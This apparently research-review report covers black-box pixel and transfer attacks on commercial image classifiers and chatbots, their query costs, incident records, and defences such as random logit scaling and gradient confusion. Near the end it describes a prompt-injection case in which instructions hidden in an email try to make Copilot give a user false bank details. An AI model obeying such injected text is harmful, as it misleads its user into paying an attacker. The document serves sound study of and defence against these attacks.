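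StyLess transferred better than the attack it builds on, with a success rate of 85.2% against 75.6%. With 1,000 pictures, that gap is far too large to be chance. The rates don't show how much of the success comes from real errors and how much from reshuffled labels. Sending the same pictures with random noise of equal strength would help separate the two.

Within 5,000 calls, SimBA succeeded on 70% of the pictures and LFBA, a label-only attack, on 25%. Part of SimBA's advantage comes from its access to scores, which LFBA could not use. The sample is also small, and with 50 pictures, SimBA's observed rate is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 81%.

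SimBA falls between the two kinds of attack. Guo and colleagues describe its changes as "sparse but sharp". In their laboratory test on a ResNet-50, each accepted step moved one colour value by 0.2, and the average straight-line distance from the original was 3.98, which implies roughly (3.98/0.2)² ≈ 400 changed values out of 150,528. But the method doesn't cap the number of pixels it changes, and 5,000 calls to Google Cloud Vision could have changed thousands of values.

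### The sparse test

When IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, interviewed Ilyas about the attack on Google, he called changing individual pixels "inefficient and impractical" for large pictures. That was a fair description of the methods of the time. Vo and colleagues later ran BruSLeAttack, which remembers which pixels have mattered, against the same service with a pixel budget of 0.5%. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels that is about 250 pixels. (Some captions in the paper's appendix give 0.05%, apparently a slip.)

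The service returns no complete list of scores, so the attacker tracked the gap between the top label and the wanted one. These are all ten results:

| Label before the attack | Label after the attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | Yellow pepper | 99 |
| Fire truck | Window | 328 |
| Mushroom | Landscape | 490 |
| Yellow lady's slipper | Flowering plant | 899 |
| Building | Gas | 983 |
| Car | Window | 1,800 |
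| Vehicle | Window | 1,830 |
| Stop sign | Material property | 2,770 |
| Watch | Jewellery | 2,900 |
| Reflex camera | Circle | 3,800 |

The average is about 1,590 queries, which an ordinary customer could easily send with a short program. Sparse-RS, with the same pixel budget and up to 5,000 queries, failed on five of the ten pictures according to the paper's tables, or four according to its text.

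This is good evidence, and the best available, that a sparse attack can work on a secret commercial model. The researchers had no access to the weights, the training data or the list of classes, yet changing half a per cent of the pixels was enough to change the label. But several of the new labels are not clearly wrong. A yellow lady's slipper is an orchid and therefore a flowering plant, a watch can be jewellery, and cars and fire trucks have windows. Only about half of the changes, such as flower to yellow pepper or building to gas, are errors that a person would recognise at once. The method may explain the choice of target labels, since the attacker can measure the gap to a target label only while the service includes that label in its reply.

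Ten pictures is also a very small sample. An attack that works on 70% of all pictures would succeed on ten in a row about once in 35 tries. A budget of 250 pixels is large compared with laboratory tests, where Sparse-RS fooled ImageNet networks on more than 90% of pictures with a budget of 50, though any wrong label counted as a success. None of the results here show how a commercial service would respond to one or five altered pixels.

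### The price of a query attack

Guo and colleagues report that Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 pictures in 2019, so 5,000 calls cost $7.50 at list price. Ilyas and colleagues report that in 2018 Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions for its model for detecting indecent pictures, after the first 2,500, which were free. At that rate, 5,000 calls would have cost a new customer about $6 and an established one $12.

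The table uses Google's 2019 price to estimate the cost of attacks from this section and the previous ones. Only the queries for BruSLeAttack were counted on a paid service. The rest were counted in laboratory tests, and attacks on a real service might well need more.

| Attack | Goal | What the attacker sees | Queries per picture | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS, 150 pixels | Any wrong label | Scores | 171 (average) | $0.26 |
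| BruSLeAttack, 250 pixels | Chosen label | Scores of the top labels | 1,590 (average) | $2.38 |
| RLGPA, about 250 pixels | Any wrong label | Label | 2,000 (budget) | $3.00 |
| One-pixel attack on ImageNet | Any wrong label | Scores | 25,600 (average when successful) | $38.40 |
| Partial-information attack, dense | Chosen label | Top label and its score | 49,624 (median) | $74.44 |
| Label-only attack of 2018, dense | Chosen label | Label | 2.7 million (median) | $4,050 |

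Fees at this level would not stop someone who needs to get only one picture past the service, unless the service hides its scores and the attacker uses an old method. They do add up for anyone with thousands of pictures, including researchers. Testing 1,000 pictures with 5,000 calls each would cost $7,500, while a transfer attack needs only one call before the attack and one after it, or $3 for all 1,000. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020), which reports another dense score-based attack on Google Cloud Vision, gives the fees as the reason for testing only 50 pictures. Guo and colleagues compared SimBA with only one other attack because the rest might have cost up to $150 per picture. Prices therefore help explain why the query attacks have the smallest samples. Google's research credits partly supported the work behind even the ten-picture sparse test.

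### Vision-language models

Since 2025, several groups have tested attacks on proprietary vision-language models, which power chatbots that accept both pictures and text. These models answer in sentences instead of choosing from a list of labels, and a typical test asks them to describe a picture. Most of the attacks are dense transfer attacks. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

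*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent attack of this kind. The attacker has a source picture, a target picture and a set of freely available image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers summarising its content. The attack changes every pixel of the source slightly until the encoders produce similar numbers for both pictures. It compares the pictures as wholes and also matches clusters of small patches. It varies brightness and colour balance during this process so that the result depends less on the quirks of any one encoder. The altered picture still looks like the source to a person, but the chatbot under attack should describe the target.

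The attack does not query the target model. Jia and colleagues report that it beat earlier transfer attacks on open and closed-source models, and they show altered pictures that led commercial chatbots to describe the target picture. They suggest that vision-language models may inherit the weaknesses of their image encoders. Many models use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP, which attackers can also use as a surrogate. The paper gives GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as examples of commercial models, but only their makers know whether they contain such an encoder.

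Other tests suggest that proprietary models are harder to attack than open ones, and that some newer models are more resistant. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found direct transfer less effective on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 than on open models, and attributes this to the greater difference between surrogate and target. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used a transfer attack that alters both a picture and its caption, then asked the model whether the two matched. GPT-5 Nano and Mini resisted this attack better than GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini. Cost also limited the tests of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to the first 1,000 pairs.

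*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) combines transfer with queries, using the target's answers to decide which parts of a picture to attack. The researchers uploaded the altered pictures through the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered panda as a dog. For a bird altered to look like a pair of scissors to the models, the answers only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. These examples are weaker evidence than a success rate, but they show that the attack can survive whatever processing a normal upload goes through.

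None of these attacks limited how many pixels they could change. A sparse transfer attack would probably do much worse, because the sparse generators in the previous section transferred poorly between networks. A sparse query attack would have to work without scores and would cost more per query.

### Repeating the tests

Tests on commercial services are harder to check than tests on public networks, whose weights anyone can download, because a company can replace its model at any time, possibly without customers noticing. Papernot and colleagues attacked Google's Prediction API, which had become part of another product by 2018. Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that year that it was a different system from Google Cloud Vision. Researchers tested Google Cloud Vision itself between 2017 and 2024, and nobody outside Google can say how many different models those tests involved. The success rates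 therefore cannot show whether attacks have become stronger or the service has become weaker.

Because commercial models are secret, researchers also can't tell why an attack gets the result it does. Brendel and colleagues found that Clarifai's models were harder to fool than ImageNet networks, but the cause might have been better training, a deliberate defence or the way Clarifai resized and compressed the pictures. In the laboratory, a researcher could isolate these factors one at a time.

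Publishing the adversarial pictures lets others partly check an attack on a commercial service. *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (LabSix, 2017) put the original and altered versions of its skiing picture online and invited readers to try them in Google's public demonstration. Anyone can repeat that check with one query. If the service now labels the altered picture "skiing", that picture no longer fools it, but a new attack on the current model might still succeed.

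## Real attackers and the comparison with social engineering

Nobody has publicly documented a real attacker searching for pixels that would fool an image classifier. Researchers or security staff carried out every known attack of this kind. Criminals do get past machine-learning systems, but in the recorded cases they used simpler methods.

### Incident records

The best-known study of the question is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group that included staff of Meta and Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. The database has since grown, reaching 1,366 incidents by March 2026 according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), so their search covered only part of what it now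 contains.

The researchers then studied the failures of a security company's deployed phishing detector, using data the company gave them. The detector uses deep learning to spot websites that imitate a real company to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, it was uncertain about 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers closely examined 100 of the rest and found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

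Examining uncertain cases was sensible because a search that stops as soon as the margin falls below zero, as Sparse-RS does, leaves the image close to the boundary between two labels. However, this sample would miss an attacker who kept going until the detector gave the wrong label with high confidence.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024), a later and larger study, also found attackers using simple methods. The researchers tested phishing detectors on more than 450,000 real phishing sites and analysed 6,000 failures by hand. Detectors that identify a company by its logo failed when the attacker left the logo out.

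Most black-box sparse attacks, including Sparse-RS, don't compute gradients, so the claim that real attackers don't compute them is weaker evidence against the use of pixel attacks than it seems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly notes that a malware attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best one. The search of the incident database is stronger evidence because it covered adversarial examples of every kind and found none.

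MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. It rates a technique "Feasible" if research has shown that it can work, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a real attacker has used it. These are some of the ratings in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026):

| Technique | What the attacker does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
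| White-box optimization | Calculates the change with full access to the model | Demonstrated |
| Black-box optimization | Searches for the change with queries | Demonstrated |
| Black-box transfer | Prepares the change on a surrogate model | Demonstrated |
| Manual modification | Changes the input by hand, by trial and error | Realized |
| Direct prompt injection | Types instructions that override a language model's own | Realized |

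The case closest to a pixel search was an exercise in which Microsoft's own attack team, the Azure Red Team, set up an automated system that kept altering an image to make a new product misclassify it. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, describes the exercise. In another exercise, described in PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, the attack depended on first breaking the model's secrecy. A team obtained the target model and its data, prepared adversarial examples offline and then sent them to the live service.

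Real attackers have fooled image systems without pixel-level attacks. Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of an early ATLAS list, includes a camera hijack on a facial recognition system, in which fraudsters in China replaced the live picture with a prepared video of another person's face. An attacker who can replace the whole picture does not need to find a few pixels that will mislead the classifier.

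Recent additions to ATLAS mostly concern other threats. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 20 new case studies and wider coverage of attacks on language models and AI agents. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also repeats the finding of Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection.

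### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover incidents that companies never made public. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself, two by poisoning and three by evasion.

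One of the three evasion cases involved job applicants who sent spam to improve their chances. The other two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that the errors were caused deliberately. The survey therefore contains no confirmed deliberate attack on an image classifier. However, one participant had seen users learn from a spam filter's replies. They tried different comments to find out what triggered the filter, then shared what they learned so that others could avoid triggering it.

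A second survey asked how much access outsiders have. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, questioned 271 practitioners, and 34.6% described a system that met the conditions for a black-box evasion attack. Only 4.1% described one that also gave outsiders access to the model. The number of queries that outsiders could send varied widely:

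| Queries allowed | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

About 24% of the practitioners allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is roughly what the stronger sparse attacks need. A limit of 100 would stop most of these attacks, but Sparse-RS fooled an ImageNet network on half of the pictures within about 25 queries by changing 150 pixels.

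These figures cover AI systems of every kind, and few participants worked with data like ImageNet's. Grosse and colleagues planned to ask whether the systems hid their confidence scores, but dropped the question after trial runs. Practitioners who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders measurably less access. The researchers suggest that business models or the type of application may matter more than security knowledge, so an outsider's limited access may often be a side effect of how a company sells its product.

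### Why attackers might not bother

Apruzzese and colleagues explain the gap between the attacks researchers study and those criminals use mainly by the time and money an attack takes. They examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Saving queries can take more working time, which may matter more to a criminal, especially when the queries cost only a few dollars.

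Real systems also have more parts than a laboratory target. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as four successive layers, the first of which are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. The result combines the outputs of several layers and does not arrive immediately. Some attackers can't start a black-box search because, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, they receive no usable feedback and may not know that a model has analysed what they sent.

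Many attackers also do not need to keep the picture almost unchanged. Someone trying to get a forbidden photograph past an upload filter can crop it, mirror it or cover part of it, as long as the intended viewers can still tell what it shows.

### What the records could miss

A lack of recorded cases is good evidence that criminals do not commonly use pixel search, but much weaker evidence that nobody has ever used it. Apruzzese and colleagues call proving the negative *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a nearly impossible proof. They acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to show it.

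Companies may also fail to notice attacks. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations. Of the 25 that answered, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and most of their security engineers could not detect attacks on them. Attacks are hard to detect, as in the two autonomous vehicle cases, because a wrong label looks the same whether an attacker or an ordinary weakness of the model caused it. To tell the difference, someone has to keep the image and examine it, or spot the long series of similar queries that came before it.

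Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* that regulators would soon require reports of AI safety incidents, but nobody had proposed a way to collect reports of security incidents. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with new ones in *When Your AI Becomes a Target* and still had only 32 incidents, too few to show how often a rare kind of attack happens.

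### Ordinary security and the limits of secrecy

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, a Schneier on Security essay first published in 2020, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues that most attackers will ignore the model and attack the ordinary software around it. His example is a model that recognises guns and turtles. An attacker could design an object that the model confuses, as researchers have done, but it would be far easier to break into the computer and swap the labels "gun" and "turtle", which would work even if the model resisted every adversarial example. Schneier compares this with encryption, where attackers usually bypass the mathematics because the software, computers and people involved are weaker.

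Several records support this view. Grosse and colleagues found that many of the 32 incidents they studied came from a failure to follow established security and privacy practices. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025) includes attacks on the systems that host AI models among its examples of recent malicious attacks.

A case in ATLAS is even more relevant to proprietary models. As MITRE describes it, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet, about 70% of which let outsiders change the contents. The packages contained 1,453 different AI models, including some for recognising faces and identity documents. However little the service revealed to its customers, an attacker could have copied the secret weights and then used the more efficient attacks that need full access, or replaced a model with an altered one.

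The opposite worry is that a company might rely on secrecy and leave the model's errors in place. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates this with a classifier that stops publishing its confidences and returns only the winning label. The attacker has fewer clues about where the errors are, but the model still labels every image as it did before. The attacker can look for the errors on a surrogate model instead.

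OpenAI's conclusion that hiding the gradient "didn't get us anywhere" is too strong. The experiments in earlier sections suggest that an attacker without scores needs very roughly ten times as many queries, and that sparse attacks transfer poorly from surrogates. Secrecy makes an attack slower and more expensive, which can be enough to make a criminal try something else. But it can't be the only protection, because the company doesn't control how patient the attacker is or how good the next search method will be.

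The two positions are compatible, because Schneier predicts where attackers will go first, while OpenAI's argument concerns the risk that remains when they turn to the model. Schneier concedes that an attacker who alters inputs is "using the ML system as intended, albeit for unintended purposes". That is safer for the attacker than breaking into a network, and it may be easier to repeat against many targets than hacking computers one at a time. Companies have the most reason to worry about attacks on the model if they have closed the easier routes or if their customers profit directly from a wrong label.

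### A caller and a search loop

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving away information or access. A typical attacker phones a company's help desk, pretends to be an employee and asks for a new password. People in computer security sometimes also use the term for attacks on AI. OpenAI, for example, has described prompt injection as a form of social engineering aimed at conversational AI.

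No published source seems to compare pixel attacks with social engineering. Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024) probably come closest in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, which studies an attack that hides one picture inside another, so that the hidden one appears when software shrinks the file. They note that social engineers can use shared pictures to deliver an attack, but call the weakness that social engineering exploits "a psychological vulnerability rather than an algorithmic flaw". The comparison is still worth examining, because pixel attacks and social engineering can both succeed against an organisation that has kept all its secrets.

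Suppose that a caller wants to take over an employee's account, and compare the calls with a score-based random search:

| Stage | Caller at a help desk | Random search on a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First try | Claims to have forgotten a password | Sends the picture with k random pixels changed |
| Reply | The clerk refuses without an employee number | The service returns "dog" with 92% confidence |
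| Next try | Calls again with a number from an old email | Swaps one changed pixel for another |
| Lesson | Keeps the details that got the call further | Keeps the swap if the confidence in "dog" fell |
| End | The clerk resets the password | The service returns a wrong label |

Social engineering resembles a black-box attack in three ways. Both attackers use a channel that the organisation keeps open on purpose. Neither needs to know how the target works internally, whether that means the clerk's thinking or the model's weights. Both also learn from refusals, and an attacker may learn faster from a helpful clerk than from a classifier, because a clerk who explains what is missing reveals more than a confidence percentage does.

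Finally, ordinary software patches do not stop either attack. A patch corrects a faulty piece of code, but a help-desk clerk's wish to help callers is part of the job, and a classifier's errors are spread over millions of weights that also produce its correct answers. Organisations therefore protect help desks with rules, such as calling the employee back on a known number. A classifier can similarly be protected by a check outside the model, such as having a person confirm any decision where a mistake would be serious.

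### Where the likeness fails

A caller's story works because the clerk understands it, so it would probably also work in different words or another language. An altered pixel has no meaning that would justify a different answer from the classifier. When Vargas and Su moved the pixels from successful attacks by one position, about two thirds of the attacks failed, although the picture looked almost the same. Training that helps a clerk recognise pressure, flattery or false urgency has no direct counterpart for a classifier.

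Pixel-level attacks can also require far more attempts than social engineering. Successful one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 needed at least 12,400 queries on average. At five minutes each, 12,400 phone calls would take 43 days without a break, and the help desk would notice long before then. A social engineer has to succeed within a few calls and so depends on preparation and skill. The gap is much smaller for the easiest sparse attacks.

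Copies of a model share the same weakness, so an attacker can, as MITRE notes, test an adversarial example once and then use it against many devices that run the model. Two clerks may react differently to the same caller, but a social engineer's story may still succeed at many companies and for many accounts. A pixel change usually works only on the picture for which the attacker found it. Some attacks in other fields work on many inputs. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* describes text that researchers could append to malicious files to get them past a commercial detector.

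A clerk may also remember a suspicious call, warn a colleague or inform the security team. A classifier processes each query separately and keeps no memory of the last one, so the company has to install other software to watch the stream of queries for suspicious activity. This is the most useful difference for a defender because it identifies a safeguard that employees partly provide unasked but that has to be added to a model.

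Phishing combines both kinds of attack, because the page has to get past a detector and then convince a person. According to Apruzzese, Conti and Wang, most earlier work had tested only the first step. They ran two studies with 470 people on how users perceive pages designed to evade detectors. Changing a page to fool the software may make it less convincing to the victim, a constraint that a pixel attack on an unattended classifier doesn't have.

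### A test on human choices

One experiment bears on how deep the first difference goes. If an automated search could steer people without telling them any story, persuasion would be less essential to manipulating humans than the help-desk example suggests. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, tried this in three simple computer games. Their method had four steps:

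1. Record how people play the game.
2. Train a neural network to predict a player's next choice from the earlier ones.
3. Train a second network, the adversary, to steer the choices of the first by trial and error.
4. Let the adversary play against new people.

In the terms used earlier, the network from step 2 is a surrogate and step 4 is a transfer attack. The adversary also adapted to each new player's choices during the game.

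In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary decided when each would give a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both, so it could not just make one option better. People still picked the adversary's target option about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. In the second game, players pressed a key for one symbol and held back for another. The adversary arranged the symbols in an order that led players to make about a quarter more mistakes than they did with a random order. In the third, people could entrust money to a partner played by the adversary, which learned to influence how much they invested.

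The experiment strengthens the comparison by showing that people, like classifiers, have regular weaknesses that a search can find without knowledge of how their brains work. The adversary exploited these weaknesses without using words. But the players had a sensible reason to follow the rewards, while the changed pixels in an attack give no sensible reason for a different answer. The adversary also shifted the average over many choices, whereas a pixel attack turns one correct answer into a wrong one. The games involved small stakes, and they don't show that a machine could find the sequence of events that makes a trained clerk reset a password.

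### Optical illusions and chosen plaintexts

OpenAI describes adversarial examples as "like optical illusions for machines". The analogy describes the error well because an illusion, unlike social engineering, misleads perception without persuading anyone. An illusion also often keeps working on people who know about it, much as a classifier repeats its error whenever it receives the same altered picture.

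However, the best-known illusions fool most people in much the same way, while a sparse attack that works on one network often fails on another. The analogy also leaves out the attacker. An illusion works without anyone questioning the viewer thousands of times, so the analogy doesn't explain why limiting queries or hiding scores might help.

A black-box attack is more like a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography than like social engineering. In a chosen-plaintext attack, someone who doesn't know the secret key chooses messages, has the target encrypt them and studies the results. For example, a device might move every letter forward in the alphabet by the same secret number of places. If the attacker submits "A" and gets back "D", the key is 3, and the attacker can read every other message. As in a black-box attack, the attacker uses the target normally, chooses the inputs, can automate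 the work and doesn't have to persuade anyone. Copies with the same key share the same weakness.

The codebreaker, though, wants the key or the content of other messages, whereas the pixel attacker wants only one wrong answer and can get it without learning any of the weights. Substitute training, which Papernot and colleagues used to build a surrogate from a service's labels, is closer to codebreaking in this respect.

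The more important difference is that a classifier's scores often show when a picture is getting closer to a wrong label, and random search depends on this. Designers of modern ciphers make sure that changing a single bit of the message changes about half of the output bits, so a nearly right guess looks no better than a completely wrong one. A classifier can't scramble its scores this way and still give its customers meaningful confidences.

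Of the three analogies, a chosen-plaintext attack therefore best describes how a pixel attack proceeds, and an optical illusion best describes the error it produces. Social engineering is most useful for thinking about the organisation, because it is a familiar example of harm done through a service that is working as intended.

### Prompt injection

The comparison with social engineering fits much better when the attack consists of words. In a prompt injection, an attacker gives a language model instructions that compete with its owner's, either directly or in a document the model will read. In one ATLAS case, researchers at the security company Zenity hid such instructions in an email to a user of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, aiming to make Copilot give the user false bank details for a payment. According to MITRE's record, the text began "Sorry, my bad, I forgot to mention something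 when giving you your instructions" and thanked the assistant for being wonderful and understanding.

A caller could try the same apology and flattery on a new employee. Unlike a speck of colour, the words carry meaning, so a different wording with the same meaning might also work. The Zenity researchers refined their text by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot before sending it to the target, as a careful caller might rehearse. Rehearsal is more reliable against software than against people, because the target copy is likely to react much like the practice copy.

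## Trials of defences that change what the attacker sees

A company can make black-box attacks harder without changing its classifier, either by altering the replies it sends or monitoring the queries it receives. Both approaches suit a model already in use and are usually much cheaper than training a new one, but neither removes the classifier's errors.

### Hiding and rounding the scores

The simplest change is to return the winning label without a confidence score. Score-based attacks then fail, but the attacker can switch to a label-only attack, which needs very roughly ten times as many queries if any wrong label will do. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) ran dense label-only attacks on an undefended ImageNet network, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. The four most efficient attacks succeeded on 99% to 100% of the images, using 8,800 to 12,400 queries on average.

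Rounding the confidences is a milder version. Suppose the raw scores of two classes differ by 5, which gives the winner a confidence of 0.9933. If the attacker narrows the gap to 4.9, the confidence falls to 0.9926. A service that rounds to whole percentages returns 99% both times, so the attacker can't see the improvement. A step of the same size is visible when the image is closer to being misclassified, since narrowing the gap from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the rounded confidence from 62% to 60%. Rounding therefore hides progress mainly at the start, when Sparse-RS changes many pixels per step anyway.

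Hiding the confidence scores hurts honest customers more than rounding them. For example, a shop might automatically accept labels with confidence above 90% and send the rest to an employee. It could still do this if the scores were rounded to whole percentages, but not if it received only the labels.

### Random logit scaling

*Random Logit Scaling*, from July 2026, describes a defence that keeps the confidences in the reply but makes them a poor guide. Logits are the raw scores that the softmax turns into confidences. For each query, the defence draws a random positive factor m and multiplies every logit by it. The order of the classes stays the same, and so does the label. With two classes whose logits differ by 1, the winner's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m)):

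```
m = 0.5   confidence 0.62
m = 1     confidence 0.73   (the true value)
m = 3     confidence 0.95
```

Suppose the gap is 1 and the attacker's first query draws a factor of 3, which gives a reply of 0.95. The attacker then swaps a pixel, which widens the gap to 1.2, and the second query draws a factor of 0.5. The reply is 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)) = 0.65, so a greedy attacker keeps the swap even though it made the attack harder. Later replies must then fall below 0.65 to count as improvements. If the next query draws a factor of 5, that requires a gap below 0.12.

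The researchers tested the defence against BruSLeAttack, the sparse attack that records which pixels have mattered. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 and 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, and allowed the attack up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | CIFAR-10, 30 pixels | ImageNet, 100 pixels | ImageNet, 300 pixels |
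|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise added to the picture | 96.9% | 99.9% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Noise added to the logits | 89.0% | 98.3% | 82.8% | 93.0% |
| Noise inside the network | 87.1% | 97.5% | 70.7% | 88.6% |
| Random scaling, factors 0.5 to 10 | 83.1% | 94.1% | 46.8% | 73.4% |
| Random scaling, factors 0.5 to 1,000 | 54.1% | 79.4% | 37.3% | 60.8% |

Random scaling worked better than every kind of noise, and the wider range of factors, from 0.5 to 1,000, worked best. This range almost hides the scores, because over 99% of its factors are above 5, and with a gap of 1, any factor above 5 gives a confidence of more than 99%.

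All the defences did worse when the attacker could change more pixels. With 300 pixels on ImageNet, successful attacks against the wider range averaged 53 queries, compared with 160 with no defence. Most of these successes probably came early, from nearly random pixels that happened to fool the classifier. False scores can't prevent early successes, because the attacker has hardly used the scores by then.

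An attacker can also send the same picture several times and average the replies. The researchers tried this with the Square attack, a dense random search, on CIFAR-10. With factors from 0.5 to 10, the success rate rose from 40% with one query per step to 55% with ten. In a separate test with 100 queries per step, it reached 74%, and it was about the same (73%) with the wider range of factors. Averaging therefore lets a patient attacker undo much of the protection, although sending one picture 100 times is easy to notice. They did not try averaging with a sparse attack.

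*Random Logit Scaling* says that the method "is not effective against decision-based attacks", since it never changes the label. The paper treats this as acceptable because label-only attacks need far more queries. Label-only results from November 2026 weaken that argument. With 5,000 queries, RLGPA fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 89% of ImageNet pictures by changing at most about 50 pixels, and random scaling would not have affected it. BruSLeAttack, which relies on scores, succeeded on only 37% to 47% of pictures when the scores were scaled, even with twice as many pixels and queries. An attacker facing this defence would probably do better with a label-only attack.

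Honest users get the same labels but less reliable confidence scores. About 95% of the factors between 0.5 and 10 are above 1, so most replies overstate the model's certainty, and the same photograph can get a score of 62% on one query and 95% on the next. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range of factors and to 4.5% with the wider one. This may not matter for sorting photographs, but it would for a medical system that refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

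### Input noise

An older defence adds faint random noise to each incoming picture. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed mathematically in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the protection depends on how large this noise is compared with the attacker's changes to the picture.

Noise does little against sparse attacks on small pictures, possibly because it changes colour values much less than the attacks do. The stronger noise setting in the table typically changes a colour value by about 5 out of 255, while a sparse attack can change one by 100 or more. On the same CIFAR-10 network, that setting reduced the success rate of the dense Square attack from 100% to 79%, but reduced that of the sparse BruSLeAttack with 10 pixels only from 99.1% to 96.9%.

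Noise also gives honest users some wrong labels. The stronger setting lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 network and 2.1 on the ImageNet one. A company could use less noise, but that would hinder the attacker less.

### AAA and its adaptive attack

Averaging works only against randomness, so other researchers have tried false scores that follow a fixed rule. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, 2022) presented AAA, which recalculates the scores so that the reported margin no longer follows the true one. In one version, the reported margin rises and falls in waves as the true margin shrinks, so real progress sometimes looks like a setback and the search gets stuck.

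In the first tests, a CIFAR-10 network with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy under 2,500 queries of the Square attack, compared with 67.44% for the best earlier defence, adversarial training. AAA also slightly improved confidence calibration without reducing accuracy. The main drawback for users is delay, because the service has to solve a small optimisation problem before each reply.

An attacker who knows AAA's rule can plan around it. *Random Logit Scaling* reports an adaptive attack that raised the success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4% on a CIFAR-10 network. Successful runs still took 2,946 queries on average, about 26 times the 115 needed without the defence. A simpler version of AAA had already failed against an adaptive attack in tests by its inventors.

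### Gradient confusion

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, published a third kind of false score in October 2026. Their defence works out a separate deception for each picture:

1. Calculate the true gradient of the margin, which the company can do because it has the weights.
2. Look for a slightly different list of confidences that would lead an attacker to infer a very different gradient.
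3. Return that list, adjusting it if necessary so that the winning label stays the same.

The researchers proved a lower bound on how often this misleads a random search. If the true and false gradients differ by an angle θ, the attacker mistakes a harmful small random step for a helpful one, or the reverse, with a probability of at least θ/180°, minus a correction that grows with step size. At 45°, that is about one small step in four. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the average angle stayed around 25° to 28°, or about one misjudged step in seven. For AAA, it settled at 8° to 10°, or about one in twenty.

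A sparse attack takes large steps, so the correction may cancel the guarantee. In tests on a CIFAR-10 network, however, three of the four defences lowered BruSLeAttack's success rate. With up to 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 79.8% of the pictures without a defence, 82.9% with input noise, 66.8% with AAA, 51.8% with random logit scaling and 38.6% with gradient confusion.

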